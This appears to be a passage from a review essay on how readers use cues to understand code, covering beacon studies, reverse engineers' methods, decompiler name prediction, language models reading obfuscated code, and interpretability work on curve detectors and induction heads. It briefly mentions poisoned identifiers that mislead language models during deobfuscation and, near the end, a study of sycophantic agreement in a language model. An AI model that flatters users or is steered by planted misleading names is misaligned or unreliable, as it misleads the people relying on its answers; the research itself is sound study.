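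Eleven programmers took part, most of them students, and three came back for a second session. Before entering the scanner, they studied short Java functions with good names and normal layout by looking at each one, recalling it and reviewing it. In the scanner, they read altered versions of these functions and decided whether each did the same job as one from the training. Siegmund and colleagues described this as comprehension with semantic cues, meaning signs of what the code is for.

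There were four versions of each function:

| | Normal layout | Disrupted layout |
|---|---|---|
| Beacons | informative names, usual line breaks | informative names, odd line breaks and gaps |
| No beacons | scrambled names, usual line breaks | scrambled names, odd line breaks and gaps |

For comparison, participants also read functions bottom-up, working out the output for a given input. Names in these functions, such as `result`, showed how the code used a variable but not what it represented. In a third task, participants looked for syntax errors.

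In the study, activation was significantly lower with semantic cues than in bottom-up reading, including in two left-hemisphere areas that are important for language. But activation did not differ significantly between the four versions, so functions with beacons produced much the same activation as functions without.

The paper's abstract presents the first result as "confirming that beacons ease comprehension", but the paper's answer to its third research question is that neither beacons nor layout seems to affect comprehension significantly. *Neural Efficiency of Top-Down Program Comprehension* (Peitek, Siegmund and colleagues, 2018), a two-page summary, is clearer. It reports the difference between the two ways of reading, then states that the researchers "failed to find a significant effect from beacons".

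The first result can't support the claim in the abstract, because half of the functions in the semantic-cue condition had no beacons. If beacons had caused the lower activation, activation for those functions should have been closer to the level for bottom-up reading, and it wasn't. Participants had also studied one set of functions shortly before but not the other, and had to recognise a function in one task but calculate an output in the other. Either difference could explain the lower activation. Siegmund and colleagues also found no difference in activation between reading with semantic cues and looking for syntax errors, and they acknowledge that their participants may have been matching patterns rather than fully understanding the code.

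Still, the second result doesn't show that beacons are useless, because the training could have hidden their effect. Someone who has just memorised a function that averages a list can recognise it by the loop and the division, whatever its variables are called. A beacon is most useful to a reader who doesn't yet know what the code is for, and these readers already knew all the functions it could be.

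Another problem is that the researchers scrambled words in the code by substituting letters. People understood the normal functions almost immediately, but scanning requires a task that lasts 20 to 30 seconds, so the researchers adjusted the difficulty of the scrambled code until people took about that long. This removed most of the speed advantage that beacons normally give, and it may also have made the versions with and without beacons more alike.

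The paper's example of a function without beacons still has some. The function's name has changed from `arrayAverage` to `ayyaoAwyyaky`, and `counter` has become `mgqakyy`, but the variables `sum` and `average` are unchanged, and the function ends by returning `average`. If the other functions were similar, the experiment compared functions that had many beacons with functions that had a few, rather than none.

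With only 11 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Practice could also have made up for the missing names, because in each round participants saw the two versions with beacons before the two without.

In one of the language areas, however, activation peaked a few seconds after the start for both versions with beacons, regardless of layout, which suggests that beacons have an effect. People may recognise a name early and spend the remaining time checking the code, in which case an average over the whole 30 seconds could hide a brief difference at the start. But the researchers noticed the peak after comparing many measurements, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

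### Expert gaze and a model of readers, 2026

Two studies from 2026 approach readers' expectations less directly. *GazePrinter* (Kuang, Söderberg and colleagues, 2026) recorded where experts looked as they tried to understand a codebase of many files, and showed this to novices working on the same code. In an experiment with 40 novices, those shown where the experts had looked went through the files in an order closer to the experts' own. They also appeared to need less time and effort.

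The result shows that novices will follow an expert's route, but they can do so without recognising anything themselves. Kuang and colleagues could show some novices randomly chosen places instead. If those novices did just as well, any highlighting would help, whether or not it marked what experts found informative.

Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tried to predict how people answer questions about code. They used Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained further on the results of 160 psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. They compared Centaur with the original Llama 3.1 on data from nine earlier studies of programmers.

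One of the nine datasets matches the fMRI experiment in its tasks and in having 14 sessions. Participants answered yes or no, so random guessing would give the actual answer a probability of 50%. Centaur typically gave it about 63% and Llama about 54% (converted from the average scores in the paper). But the predictions changed relatively little when the researchers removed the code from the models' input. If a model can predict people's answers nearly as well without the code, we can't learn much from it about which parts of the code they used.

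Centaur's failures may be more relevant to misleading cues. It was significantly better than Llama on seven of the nine datasets. The other two both concerned "atoms of confusion", small patterns in code that people are known to misread, though Centaur had a small advantage on a third dataset about such patterns. Lehmen and colleagues suggest that these patterns may involve mental processes that are rare in Centaur's training data. If that is right, a model could predict readers well on ordinary code and still fail to predict where they will misread it. This remains a guess, because there are only three datasets about such patterns and two of them come from the same earlier paper.

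## Reading programs without the author's names, 2019 to 2026

Reverse engineers work out what a program does without its source code, often to analyse malware or find security flaws. They usually have only a binary with few names left in it, and some authors also scramble their code to keep people from reading it. Binaries are the closest case in software to a trained network, but they are easier to understand because a person planned the loops and functions before the compiler translated them.

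### How reverse engineers work

For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience. Eleven looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. Each chose a program they had recently worked on and went through the analysis again while the interviewer asked about each step. The interviews took 70 minutes on average, although the original work had taken from several hours to weeks.

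The work had three phases. It began with an overview, because none of the 16 had known how their program was organised. Seven had an intuition from experience about what such a program would do. In Brooks's terms, they had a primary hypothesis but didn't know where to look for evidence. Fifteen listed the pieces of text in the binary and its calls to system and library functions. One started his program and got a pop-up about the limits of the free version. He saw nowhere to enter a code, so he guessed that the program checked the licence over the web. He then searched the binary for the pop-up's text, expecting to find the check nearby.

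In the second phase, they picked promising functions and skimmed them for beacons.

| Beacon | People who used it (of 16) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to system or library functions | 15 | a call to `GetProcAddress` |
| Text | 15 | the addresses of well-known websites |
| Control-flow shapes | 13 | a branch that compares one value with several constants |
| Constants | 11 | a count from 0 to 51 |
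| Variable names, where any remained | 11 | `hold` |
| The compiler's choice of instructions | 8 | instructions that save values when a function starts |
| Position in the program's run | 6 | a function that runs after the main one, probably to clean up |

One participant, reading a short function line by line, saw a count from 0 to 51 and thought of a pack of cards. He then saw the variable `hold`, a poker term, and stopped reading because he thought he knew enough. Neither cue is conclusive alone, since a year also has 52 weeks, but together they make a card game much more likely. Twelve of the 16 participants drew conclusions from particular sequences of cues like this.

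`GetProcAddress` finds other functions while a program is running, so malware can use it to keep suspicious calls off the list that an analyst normally checks first. The participant who noticed it took it as a sign that the program was hiding something and that other cues were therefore missing.

Another participant was reading malware with meaningless names such as `zzo` and `wep`. He recognised the addresses of Microsoft, Google and Bing, saw that the code sent a request to each, and concluded that it was testing for an internet connection. Votipka and colleagues accept this reading. But the code also takes the date from the website's reply and appears to return it if it is later than the start of 2014. A simple connection test wouldn't need a date, so the function may also have been meant to get a reliable one.

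The third phase began when people had a specific question. Thirteen people ran the program under chosen conditions, and 12 used a debugger, which can pause a program and show what is in its memory. Seven changed values while the program was running, and five altered the binary itself. One had malware that checked whether it was running in a debugger, so he changed the check so that it never detected one. Nine people read line by line, though never more than 50 lines, either because there were only a few simple lines or because the program was hard to run, as with the software from a cheap camera. People then went back to skimming, with better hypotheses based on what they had learned.

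The participants already knew how each analysis had ended, so they may have shown more of the cues that worked than of those that didn't, although the interviewer asked for both. The counts in the table also don't show how often each beacon was right.

### Tools that guess the missing names

Nine of the 16 used a decompiler, which translates a binary back into something like source code. Chen, Lacomis and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types*, explain that a decompiler can reconstruct structure, but that comments and variable names are "technically impossible to recover". A sort might look like this after decompiling (the example is invented, and tidier than most real output):

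```
for ( i = 0; i < a2 - 1; ++i )
    for ( j = 0; j < a2 - 1 - i; ++j )
        if ( a1[j] < a1[j + 1] )
        {
            v5 = a1[j];
            a1[j] = a1[j + 1];
            a1[j + 1] = v5;
        }
```

The decompiled code still contains the comparison and the swap, Brooks's standard beacon, but it no longer shows what the program sorts or why. The decompiler generated the names `a1` and `v5`. It can sometimes infer a slightly better name from how the program uses a variable. In an example from *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023), it produced `n`, which suggests a length, where the programmer had written `ip_hdrlen`, the length of the header on a packet of internet data.

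Since names follow habits, a neural network can learn to guess them. The developers of *DIRE* (2019) built a collection of training examples from 164,632 binaries, and their tool predicted the programmer's exact name up to 74.3% of the time. DIRTY, the later tool by Chen and colleagues, guessed 66.4% of names and 75.8% of data types exactly on a different collection. (A type says what kind of thing a variable holds, such as a number or a piece of text.)

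These tools predict what programmers usually call a variable used in a given way. They cannot recover a name that is no longer in the file, so each name they supply is a hypothesis. A name in the original source code is at least some evidence of what the programmer intended. A predicted name looks the same, but it adds no information about the program beyond what the tool inferred from the code.

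### Do guessed names help readers?

In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations* (2025), Yang, Grandel and colleagues tested DIRTY on 40 people with reverse-engineering experience, 30 of them students. Each person answered two questions about each of four decompiled functions. They saw each function with either the decompiler's placeholders or DIRTY's names and types, chosen at random.

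The names and types made no significant difference to accuracy or speed. The estimated odds of a correct answer were about 7% lower with DIRTY, but the margin of error runs from roughly 40% lower to 45% higher, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit or real harm.

One question shows how a guessed name can do harm. The function visits every item in a tree, a branching data structure, and calls another function on each item. Its three inputs are the tree, the function to call, and some extra information to pass along. Participants had to match each input to its purpose. The important line looked like this, first with placeholders and then with DIRTY's names:

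```
v5  = a2(a3, a1);
ret = (e)(cmp, t);
```

The program calls `e`, the input in front of the brackets, but the name `cmp`, short for "compare", wrongly suggests that the other input is the function. DIRTY had generated two plausible names and attached them to the wrong inputs. Almost everyone who saw placeholder names answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's version got it wrong.

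This was one of eight questions, and a strict correction for multiple comparisons would raise p from about .01 to about .08, making the difference no longer significant. Besides lacking misleading names, the plain version had the advantage of correctly declaring `a2` to be a function. However, participants' explanations support the idea that the names misled them. Those who answered correctly said they had looked at how the code used each input, while those who answered incorrectly said they had relied on the names and types. The latter group trusted a cue without checking it, much as some of Avidan and Feitelson's Java developers did with `replaceChars`.

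Across all the functions, participants who answered incorrectly tended to rate DIRTY's types as more helpful. Too much trust may have caused their mistakes, or weaker readers may depend more on whatever help they get. People strongly preferred DIRTY's names to placeholders, but this evidently doesn't mean they understood more. On one function, they did better with DIRTY but complained about its types.

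Yang and colleagues also found that answers were often slower when names were closer to the originals. This is weak evidence against accurate names, because there were only four functions and the ones with the closest names may have been harder.

### Working with a language model

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs of 26 functions each. Each person had help from a language model, GPT-4o by default, with one of them. The model could summarise or rename a function, identify a known algorithm or look for vulnerabilities. The researchers scored participants' written explanations out of eight and divided the score by the time taken.

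With the model's help, novices scored about 98% more points per minute and came close to the experts, who gained little. However, the paper gives the novices' unaided rate as 0.06 in one place and 0.04 in another, and their rate with help as 0.07. Only 0.04 is compatible with a near-doubling. The 0.06 may be an average over both conditions.

The model was good at recognising standard algorithms. It gave suitable names to 85% of the functions that contained one, compared with 66% for people. (The paper reports this difference as significant but gives p = 0.4, probably a misprint for 0.04.) On the other functions, the model scored 57% and people 65%, a difference that was not significant. Standard algorithms take much the same form in many programs, so both a model and an experienced reader can learn to recognise them, whereas custom code contains fewer familiar patterns.

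Participants who wrote more names, comments and types themselves tended to understand the program better. The names, comments and types that the model added directly showed no such relationship. Basque and colleagues suggest that people learn by naming things because they have to commit to a hypothesis about what a function does. Participants may instead have found functions easier to name once they understood them. An experimenter could test these explanations by asking some participants to name every function and forbidding others to name any.

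Misunderstandings appeared in ten explanations written with the model's help and ten written without it, so the model did not make them more common. But it did introduce a new kind. After the model suggested a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program writes more data than its allotted space can hold, three people reported one that did not exist. They spent far longer than average on the functions where they reported it.

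Newer models can do the whole job alone. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave the same two programs to nine models, which could request code from a decompiler but could not run anything. A statistical test indicated that GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored no more than one point out of seven below the best human group on both programs. The other six were less consistent. Another model, GPT-5.1, graded the explanations, though the researchers checked its grading against explanations that experts had scored.

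The successful models read differently from people. Human participants followed the program's structure and kept returning to functions they had seen, while the models jumped around, requested large amounts of code and rarely looked at anything twice. People need beacons partly because they can't read everything, but a model can take in a program of 26 functions almost whole. Longer programs don't always fit, and then a model also has to choose where to look. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real binaries and found that between 1.9% and 39.1% of the decompiled programs, depending on the group, were too long even for a model that can hold a million tokens (words or parts of words).

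### Do language models depend on names?

Doria and colleagues also gave the models richer versions of the code, including the original source. This helped the open-weight models, which anyone can download, but made no significant difference to the leading commercial ones. The result is weak evidence that the best models can do without names, because each comparison had only five runs per side and both programs relied on standard algorithms such as Base64 encoding, which can be recognisable from their structure.

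In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested the question more directly by renaming everything in a program without changing its behaviour. The new names included neutral placeholders such as `var1`, strings of near-identical characters, medical terms, and misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

Four models first summarised programs from two collections. ClassEval consists of Python classes with descriptive names, including a Minesweeper game. LiveCodeBench consists of solutions to programming competition problems, in which names are often one or two letters long. GPT-4o scored the summaries out of 100.

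| Model | ClassEval, real names | ClassEval, renamed | LiveCodeBench, real names | LiveCodeBench, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

(The ClassEval scores are for summaries of whole classes.)

GPT-4o recognised the Minesweeper game when the code had its real names, but without them it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Losing the names made much less difference for the competition programs, because their purpose is an algorithm that is still visible in the code.

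A model can read code well and still score lower on ClassEval, because renaming can remove information that isn't anywhere else in the code. Even a perfect reader would then have to guess, for example, whether `overdue` was about invoices or library books.

Le and colleagues have better evidence from a second task, in which a model predicts a program's output. Names don't affect the output, so a reader who follows the computation should do just as well without them. But removing them lowered the share of correct first answers from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. Le and colleagues think that models use names to recall programs they have seen in training. Some of the drop could also occur because long strings of similar characters are easy for both models and people to mix up.

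False names can do more damage than meaningless ones. According to *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that misleading or shuffled names hurt an older family of code models more than random strings did. In the paper's own case study, Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names from the original when it reconstructed obfuscated code. A model could keep a false name and still correctly identify what the function does, but the next person to read the cleaned-up code may well trust the name.

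Renamed source code is still easier to read than a binary in one respect, because it keeps the programmer's exact statements. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) likewise warns against treating obscured names and names removed from a binary as the same problem. The losses Le and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to binaries. Their models are also older than those that did well on Doria and colleagues' two programs.

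### Cues that nobody left for a reader

Some cues survive compiling because the program can't work without them. It has to call the operating system to open a file, and it has to contain any message it shows to a user. An encryption algorithm needs its particular constants to produce the right result. Other cues are by-products, such as the standard instructions that a compiler puts at the start of a function. Experienced reverse engineers have seen enough binaries to know what usually goes with each of these cues, even though none is there to explain the program.

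Such cues can be misleading or inconclusive. Malware authors can keep text encrypted until the program runs, or add text that has no purpose. Constants are harder to fake without breaking the program, but different algorithms can share them. A participant in Votipka and colleagues' study said that searching online for a constant from MD5, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint, identifies the algorithm. That is nearly right, but SHA-1, another fingerprinting algorithm, also uses MD5's four starting values.

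Reverse engineers can settle many of these doubts by running the program. A participant who suspected that some malware used Blowfish, a standard encryption method, compared its code with a public version, then ran both on a file of zeros to see whether the results matched. Code with one altered step could still look like Blowfish but would almost certainly give a different result. The three people who reported a non-existent buffer overflow couldn't check their answer this way because Basque and colleagues had ruled out running the programs. They discarded the results of one participant who had done so. With a debugger, the three could have sent the program an overlong input and watched what happened to its memory.

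A wrong guess about what code does can survive a test run if the input is poorly chosen. The bubble sort with its comparison removed only reverses a list, but it turns 2, 5, 9 into 9, 5, 2, just as a descending sort would. The input 5, 9, 2 would expose the mistake. To choose such an input deliberately, the reader has to think of something else the code might be doing and find a case where the two behaviors would give different results.

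## Recognisable cues in neural networks, from 2020

In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI proposed studying trained networks one neuron and one connection at a time. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks contain features that people can understand, the weights between features form circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called the third claim universality.

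Reading networks by cues depends particularly on the claim about universality. Programmers can use what they know about swaps because the next program may well contain one. If every network solved its problems in its own way, a researcher who had worked out one network would have to start again with the next. Olah and colleagues thought their kind of research could continue even then, but researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

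### Networks and compiled programs

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared a trained network with a compiled program, part by part:

| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| The binary | The weights |
| The processor that runs it | The architecture, or plan of layers |
| The contents of memory | The activations |
| A variable, or its place in memory | A neuron or the direction of a feature |

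The comparison with programs gives a reason to read a network's weights. Even an image of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰, so nobody can find out what a network does by trying every input. The same is true of a large program, but reverse engineers can still understand it because a finite list of instructions determines what it does on every input. A network's weights also determine what the network does on every input.

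Olah sees finding the variables as the central task. The statement `y = x + 5` means little to someone who doesn't know what `x` and `y` are. Likewise, a weight means little until the researcher knows what the two neurons it connects respond to.

Most bytes in a program's memory hold one thing, so a reverse engineer can usually divide memory into variables. Neurons can only sometimes be read this way. One neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

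Compilers also put several variables into one processor register, but usually at different times, and a reverse engineer can follow the instructions to see which variable is there. The features of a polysemantic neuron have no such order in time, so its activation on any image could come from a cat or a car.

Olah and colleagues traced one way that a neuron comes to respond to unrelated things. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, one neuron detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers call this superposition and think it lets the network use fewer neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still separate the two.

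Reverse engineers also know that a person planned the variables and functions in a binary, but nobody planned a network's features. Olah admits that "feature" is hard to define, because a definition based on properties people can name leaves out any they can't. A researcher who searches a network for nameable variables could therefore find some and still miss much of what the network computes.

### Curve detectors

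Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 for *Curve Detectors*, although they had expected to spend a week. Each neuron responds to curved edges in one orientation. Together they cover most orientations.

The layer before contains cruder curve detectors. A full detector combines their activations over a 5 by 5 grid of neighbouring positions, so 25 weights connect it to each type of early detector. When researchers lay out the weights from the early detector with the same orientation, the positive ones form the shape of the curve. For an arch, the grid might look like this (the numbers are invented):

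```
-1   2   2   2  -1
 2  -1  -1  -1   2
-1   0   0   0  -1
 0   0   0   0   0
 0   0   0   0   0
```

If the early detector has an activation of 1 at the five positions along the arch and 0 everywhere else, the sum is 5 × 2 = 10. A straight line along the top row would give −1 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 4, even if the early detector responded to it as strongly as to a curve. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arch, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the sum.

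The arc of positive weights is a cue that a researcher can learn to recognise, like a swap inside nested loops. But it indicates a curve detector only because the earlier neurons detect curves. If they detected fur, the same 25 weights would detect a curved strip of fur. A programmer can recognise a swap without knowing what the two values are, whereas the researcher first has to interpret the previous layer, which requires interpreting the layer before that, and so on back to the pixels.

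Olah and colleagues therefore list seven tests of what such a neuron does:

| Test | Result for curve detectors |
|---|---|
| Adjust an image until it activates the neuron as strongly as possible | The image shows a curve |
| Collect photographs that activate the neuron | Strong activations come from curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones from poorer curves |
| Draw artificial shapes | Curves near the expected orientation activate it; straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly |
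| Rotate a photograph | One neuron's activation fades as that of the next orientation rises |
| Read the incoming weights | They form a method for detecting curves |
| See which later neurons use the output | They detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes |
| Set the weights of a replacement by hand | It behaves much like the original |

The tests have different weaknesses, so together they are more convincing than any one of them. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks, so someone who looked only at photographs might conclude that it detects clocks. Plain drawings of curves rule this out, because they also activate it, by up to 24 standard deviations above its average. But drawings can't show what the neuron usually responds to in real photographs.

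To find that out, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. He did this without seeing how strongly each image had activated 3b:379. The images with the strongest activations were reliably curves. But the neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of the curves seem to fall among the images that activated it weakly or not at all. In the terms used earlier for beacons, a strong activation is good evidence of a curve, but a weak one does little to rule one out.

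Cammarata and colleagues found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. They attribute the rest to noisy images and labelling errors. A visualisation of what had activated the neuron showed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. They may well be right, but correcting the labels this way relies partly on the neuron being tested, so a second person's labels would be a better check.

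The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in a curve's angle or bend can move a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. In the next layer, one neuron looks like a detector of upward curves, but it also has puzzling responses at two other angles. It turns out to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side.

For the last of the seven tests in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a network by hand, following the method they had read from InceptionV1. The hand-built network's curve neurons responded much like the originals across a range of sizes and orientations, so the method is enough to detect curves. InceptionV1 also contains many small weights that they couldn't explain, and this test doesn't show that those weights have no effect.

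Studying single neurons had caused researchers to miss some curve detectors altogether. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the network with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises the autoencoder for using many directions at once. Some of the learned directions were curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered.

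Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both orientations. The third feature weakened when Gorton increased the penalty, which suggests it came from a flaw in the method. But a heavier penalty might also break up a feature that the network uses, so this isn't conclusive. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey.

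### Induction heads

The best-known cue in language models concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied them in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. In a text of the form "A B ... A", an induction head makes B more likely to come next.

Take a text that begins "Dr Okafor called. Later Dr", and treat each word as one token:

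| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Dr | Okafor | called | Later | Dr |

In small models, two heads in different layers produce the prediction. The first copies information about each token to the next position, so position 2 holds both "Okafor" and a record that "Dr" came before it. At position 5, the second head, the induction head, compares the current token, "Dr", with these records. Position 2 matches, so it might receive an attention share of A₅₂ = 0.9. The weighted sum that the head sends to position 5 is then mostly information from "Okafor", which makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word.

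The method works even for names that weren't in the model's training data, because it depends only on the order of the tokens. It fails when a text departs from its earlier pattern. Olsson and colleagues looked at the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. A model became worse at predicting "Potter" there after it formed induction heads.

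Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, prefix matching and copying. In prefix matching, the head attends to tokens that came right after earlier copies of the current token. In copying, the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

They test for both on random tokens that repeat. In the version by Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, a model reads 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. At each token of the second copy, the researchers record the attention share that the head gives to the token that came next in the first copy:

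prefix-matching score = (1/50) Σᵢ A(token i of second copy → token i + 1 of first copy)

They average this over 1,000 random sequences. In the short sequence "lamp seven of grey lamp seven of grey", a head might give 0.9 of its attention at the second "lamp" to the first "seven", 0.8 at the second "seven" to the first "of", and 0.7 at the second "of" to the first "grey". Its score, averaged over those three tokens, is 0.8.

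Repeated random text rules out other explanations for why an attention head favours a token. In ordinary text, a head might favour "Okafor" after "Dr" because names usually follow titles, or because it attends to every name. In a repeated random list, only the earlier copy predicts the next token.

Researchers can measure copying with direct logit attribution, which calculates how much an attention head's output adds directly to the logit of the token it attends to. A head scores high on prefix matching and low on copying if it attends to the right earlier token but has no direct effect on that token's logit.

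Both scores describe what a head does on random text, where it has nothing to do but repeat. Olsson and colleagues picked out three heads from a model with 13 billion parameters, or weights:

| What the head does in ordinary or structured text | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats earlier phrases | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Attends to the matching word in another language | 0.20 | 0.85 |
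| Finds earlier lines of the same type | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The third head was tested on lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, even when a line of a different type shared a word with the current one. All three heads pass the test for an induction head, but a researcher who saw only their scores would probably expect them all to behave like the first.

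A high score doesn't show how a head works either. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different method in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In this method, the earlier head finds the previous "Dr" and copies its position number, 1, to the current position. The induction head then adds one and attends to position 2. The result is the same, just as a call to `sort` gives the same result as two nested loops with a swap.

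### The claim about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. All those with more than one layer formed induction heads during a short period early on, when in-context learning also improved sharply, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error). But they noted that another change could have caused both. The models might have been learning to combine the work of different layers, which would make many other mechanisms possible too.

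To test the connection, they altered the architecture so that a single head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise showed little in-context learning, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier in training. They also removed heads from small models. In those with attention heads but no layers of ordinary neurons, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. They did not run this test on large models, where they described their evidence as correlational and rated its strength as medium.

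Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean something else, the ability to learn a task from a few examples. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a model should answer "slow". The word "slow" is not in the prompt, so an induction head can't produce it by copying.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task as a whole. They found the function-vector heads by giving a model examples with shuffled answers, from which it can't learn the task, and replacing one head's output with its average output on correct examples. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

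They then removed heads of each type from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models on 19 tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones, provided that the strongest function-vector heads were kept. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage, even when the strongest induction heads were kept.

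The results changed when Yin and Steinhardt used the 2022 measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. Their work undermines the claim that induction heads drive learning from examples, but it does less to weaken the original claim about later tokens. Some of the disagreement arose because the same name was used for both abilities.

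A high induction score, the cue for an induction head, can also pick out function-vector heads. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors did not overlap, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. But in most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A researcher who removed heads with high induction scores would therefore remove some function-vector heads too, and could attribute the damage to induction. Yin and Steinhardt avoided this by keeping the top heads of one type in place when they removed heads of the other. Their experiment can't show which behaviour matters in a head that does both.

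The same head can also change during training. In the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, but no heads changed from function-vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction is a simpler method from which the function-vector method develops. A head may also learn to do both, in which case its induction score would fall even though it could still perform induction.

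### Why cues recur, and how often

Programs share patterns because programmers pick up habits from one another and write for readers. If networks share patterns, it is probably because their data, architecture and training are similar.

Olah and colleagues had only what they called "anecdotal" evidence that curve detectors recur across networks. They had found the detectors in four families of image classifier with different architectures, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet collection. The same four families contained high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Researchers had not expected this feature, so its recurrence is a little more impressive than that of curve detectors, although after the first network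 they knew what to look for.

The induction experiments give more evidence about the causes. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture, one-layer models acquired an ability they had lacked. The same sudden change occurred when they trained some small models on a different collection of text, so the change doesn't depend on one dataset. But all their models were transformers that learned to predict the next token, and most text contains repeated names and phrases. Induction might not be useful in a network with a different architecture or purpose.

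This could make network cues less durable than they look. Programmers have a reason to keep a convention, because abandoning it inconveniences their colleagues. Training doesn't reward a network for being readable, so a pattern is likely to persist only while it helps to reduce errors and remains easy to learn. Swaps became rarer in source code once languages offered a ready-made `sort`, and induction heads could likewise become rarer if the architecture changes.

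The behaviour has so far appeared in many language models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models and found at least one head in each with a prefix-matching score between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Induction heads also occur in much larger models. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that in OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters, heads important for learning from examples generally had higher prefix-matching scores than those important for tasks without examples.

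Induction heads make up a small share of all attention heads, and the share depends on the definition. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B had a prefix-matching score of at least 0.3, and some reached 0.98. They did not use copying to identify induction heads because less relevant heads also tend to copy. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise argues that copying is spread over nearly all heads and so distinguishes induction heads poorly.

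*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counted a head as an induction head only if it scored above the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. Only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (0.7%) qualified. By definition, about 51 heads pass each threshold, so about 2.6 would pass both if the two scores were unrelated (1,024 × 0.05 × 0.05). Seven is more than that, but about 44 of the 51 best prefix matchers were not among the best copiers.

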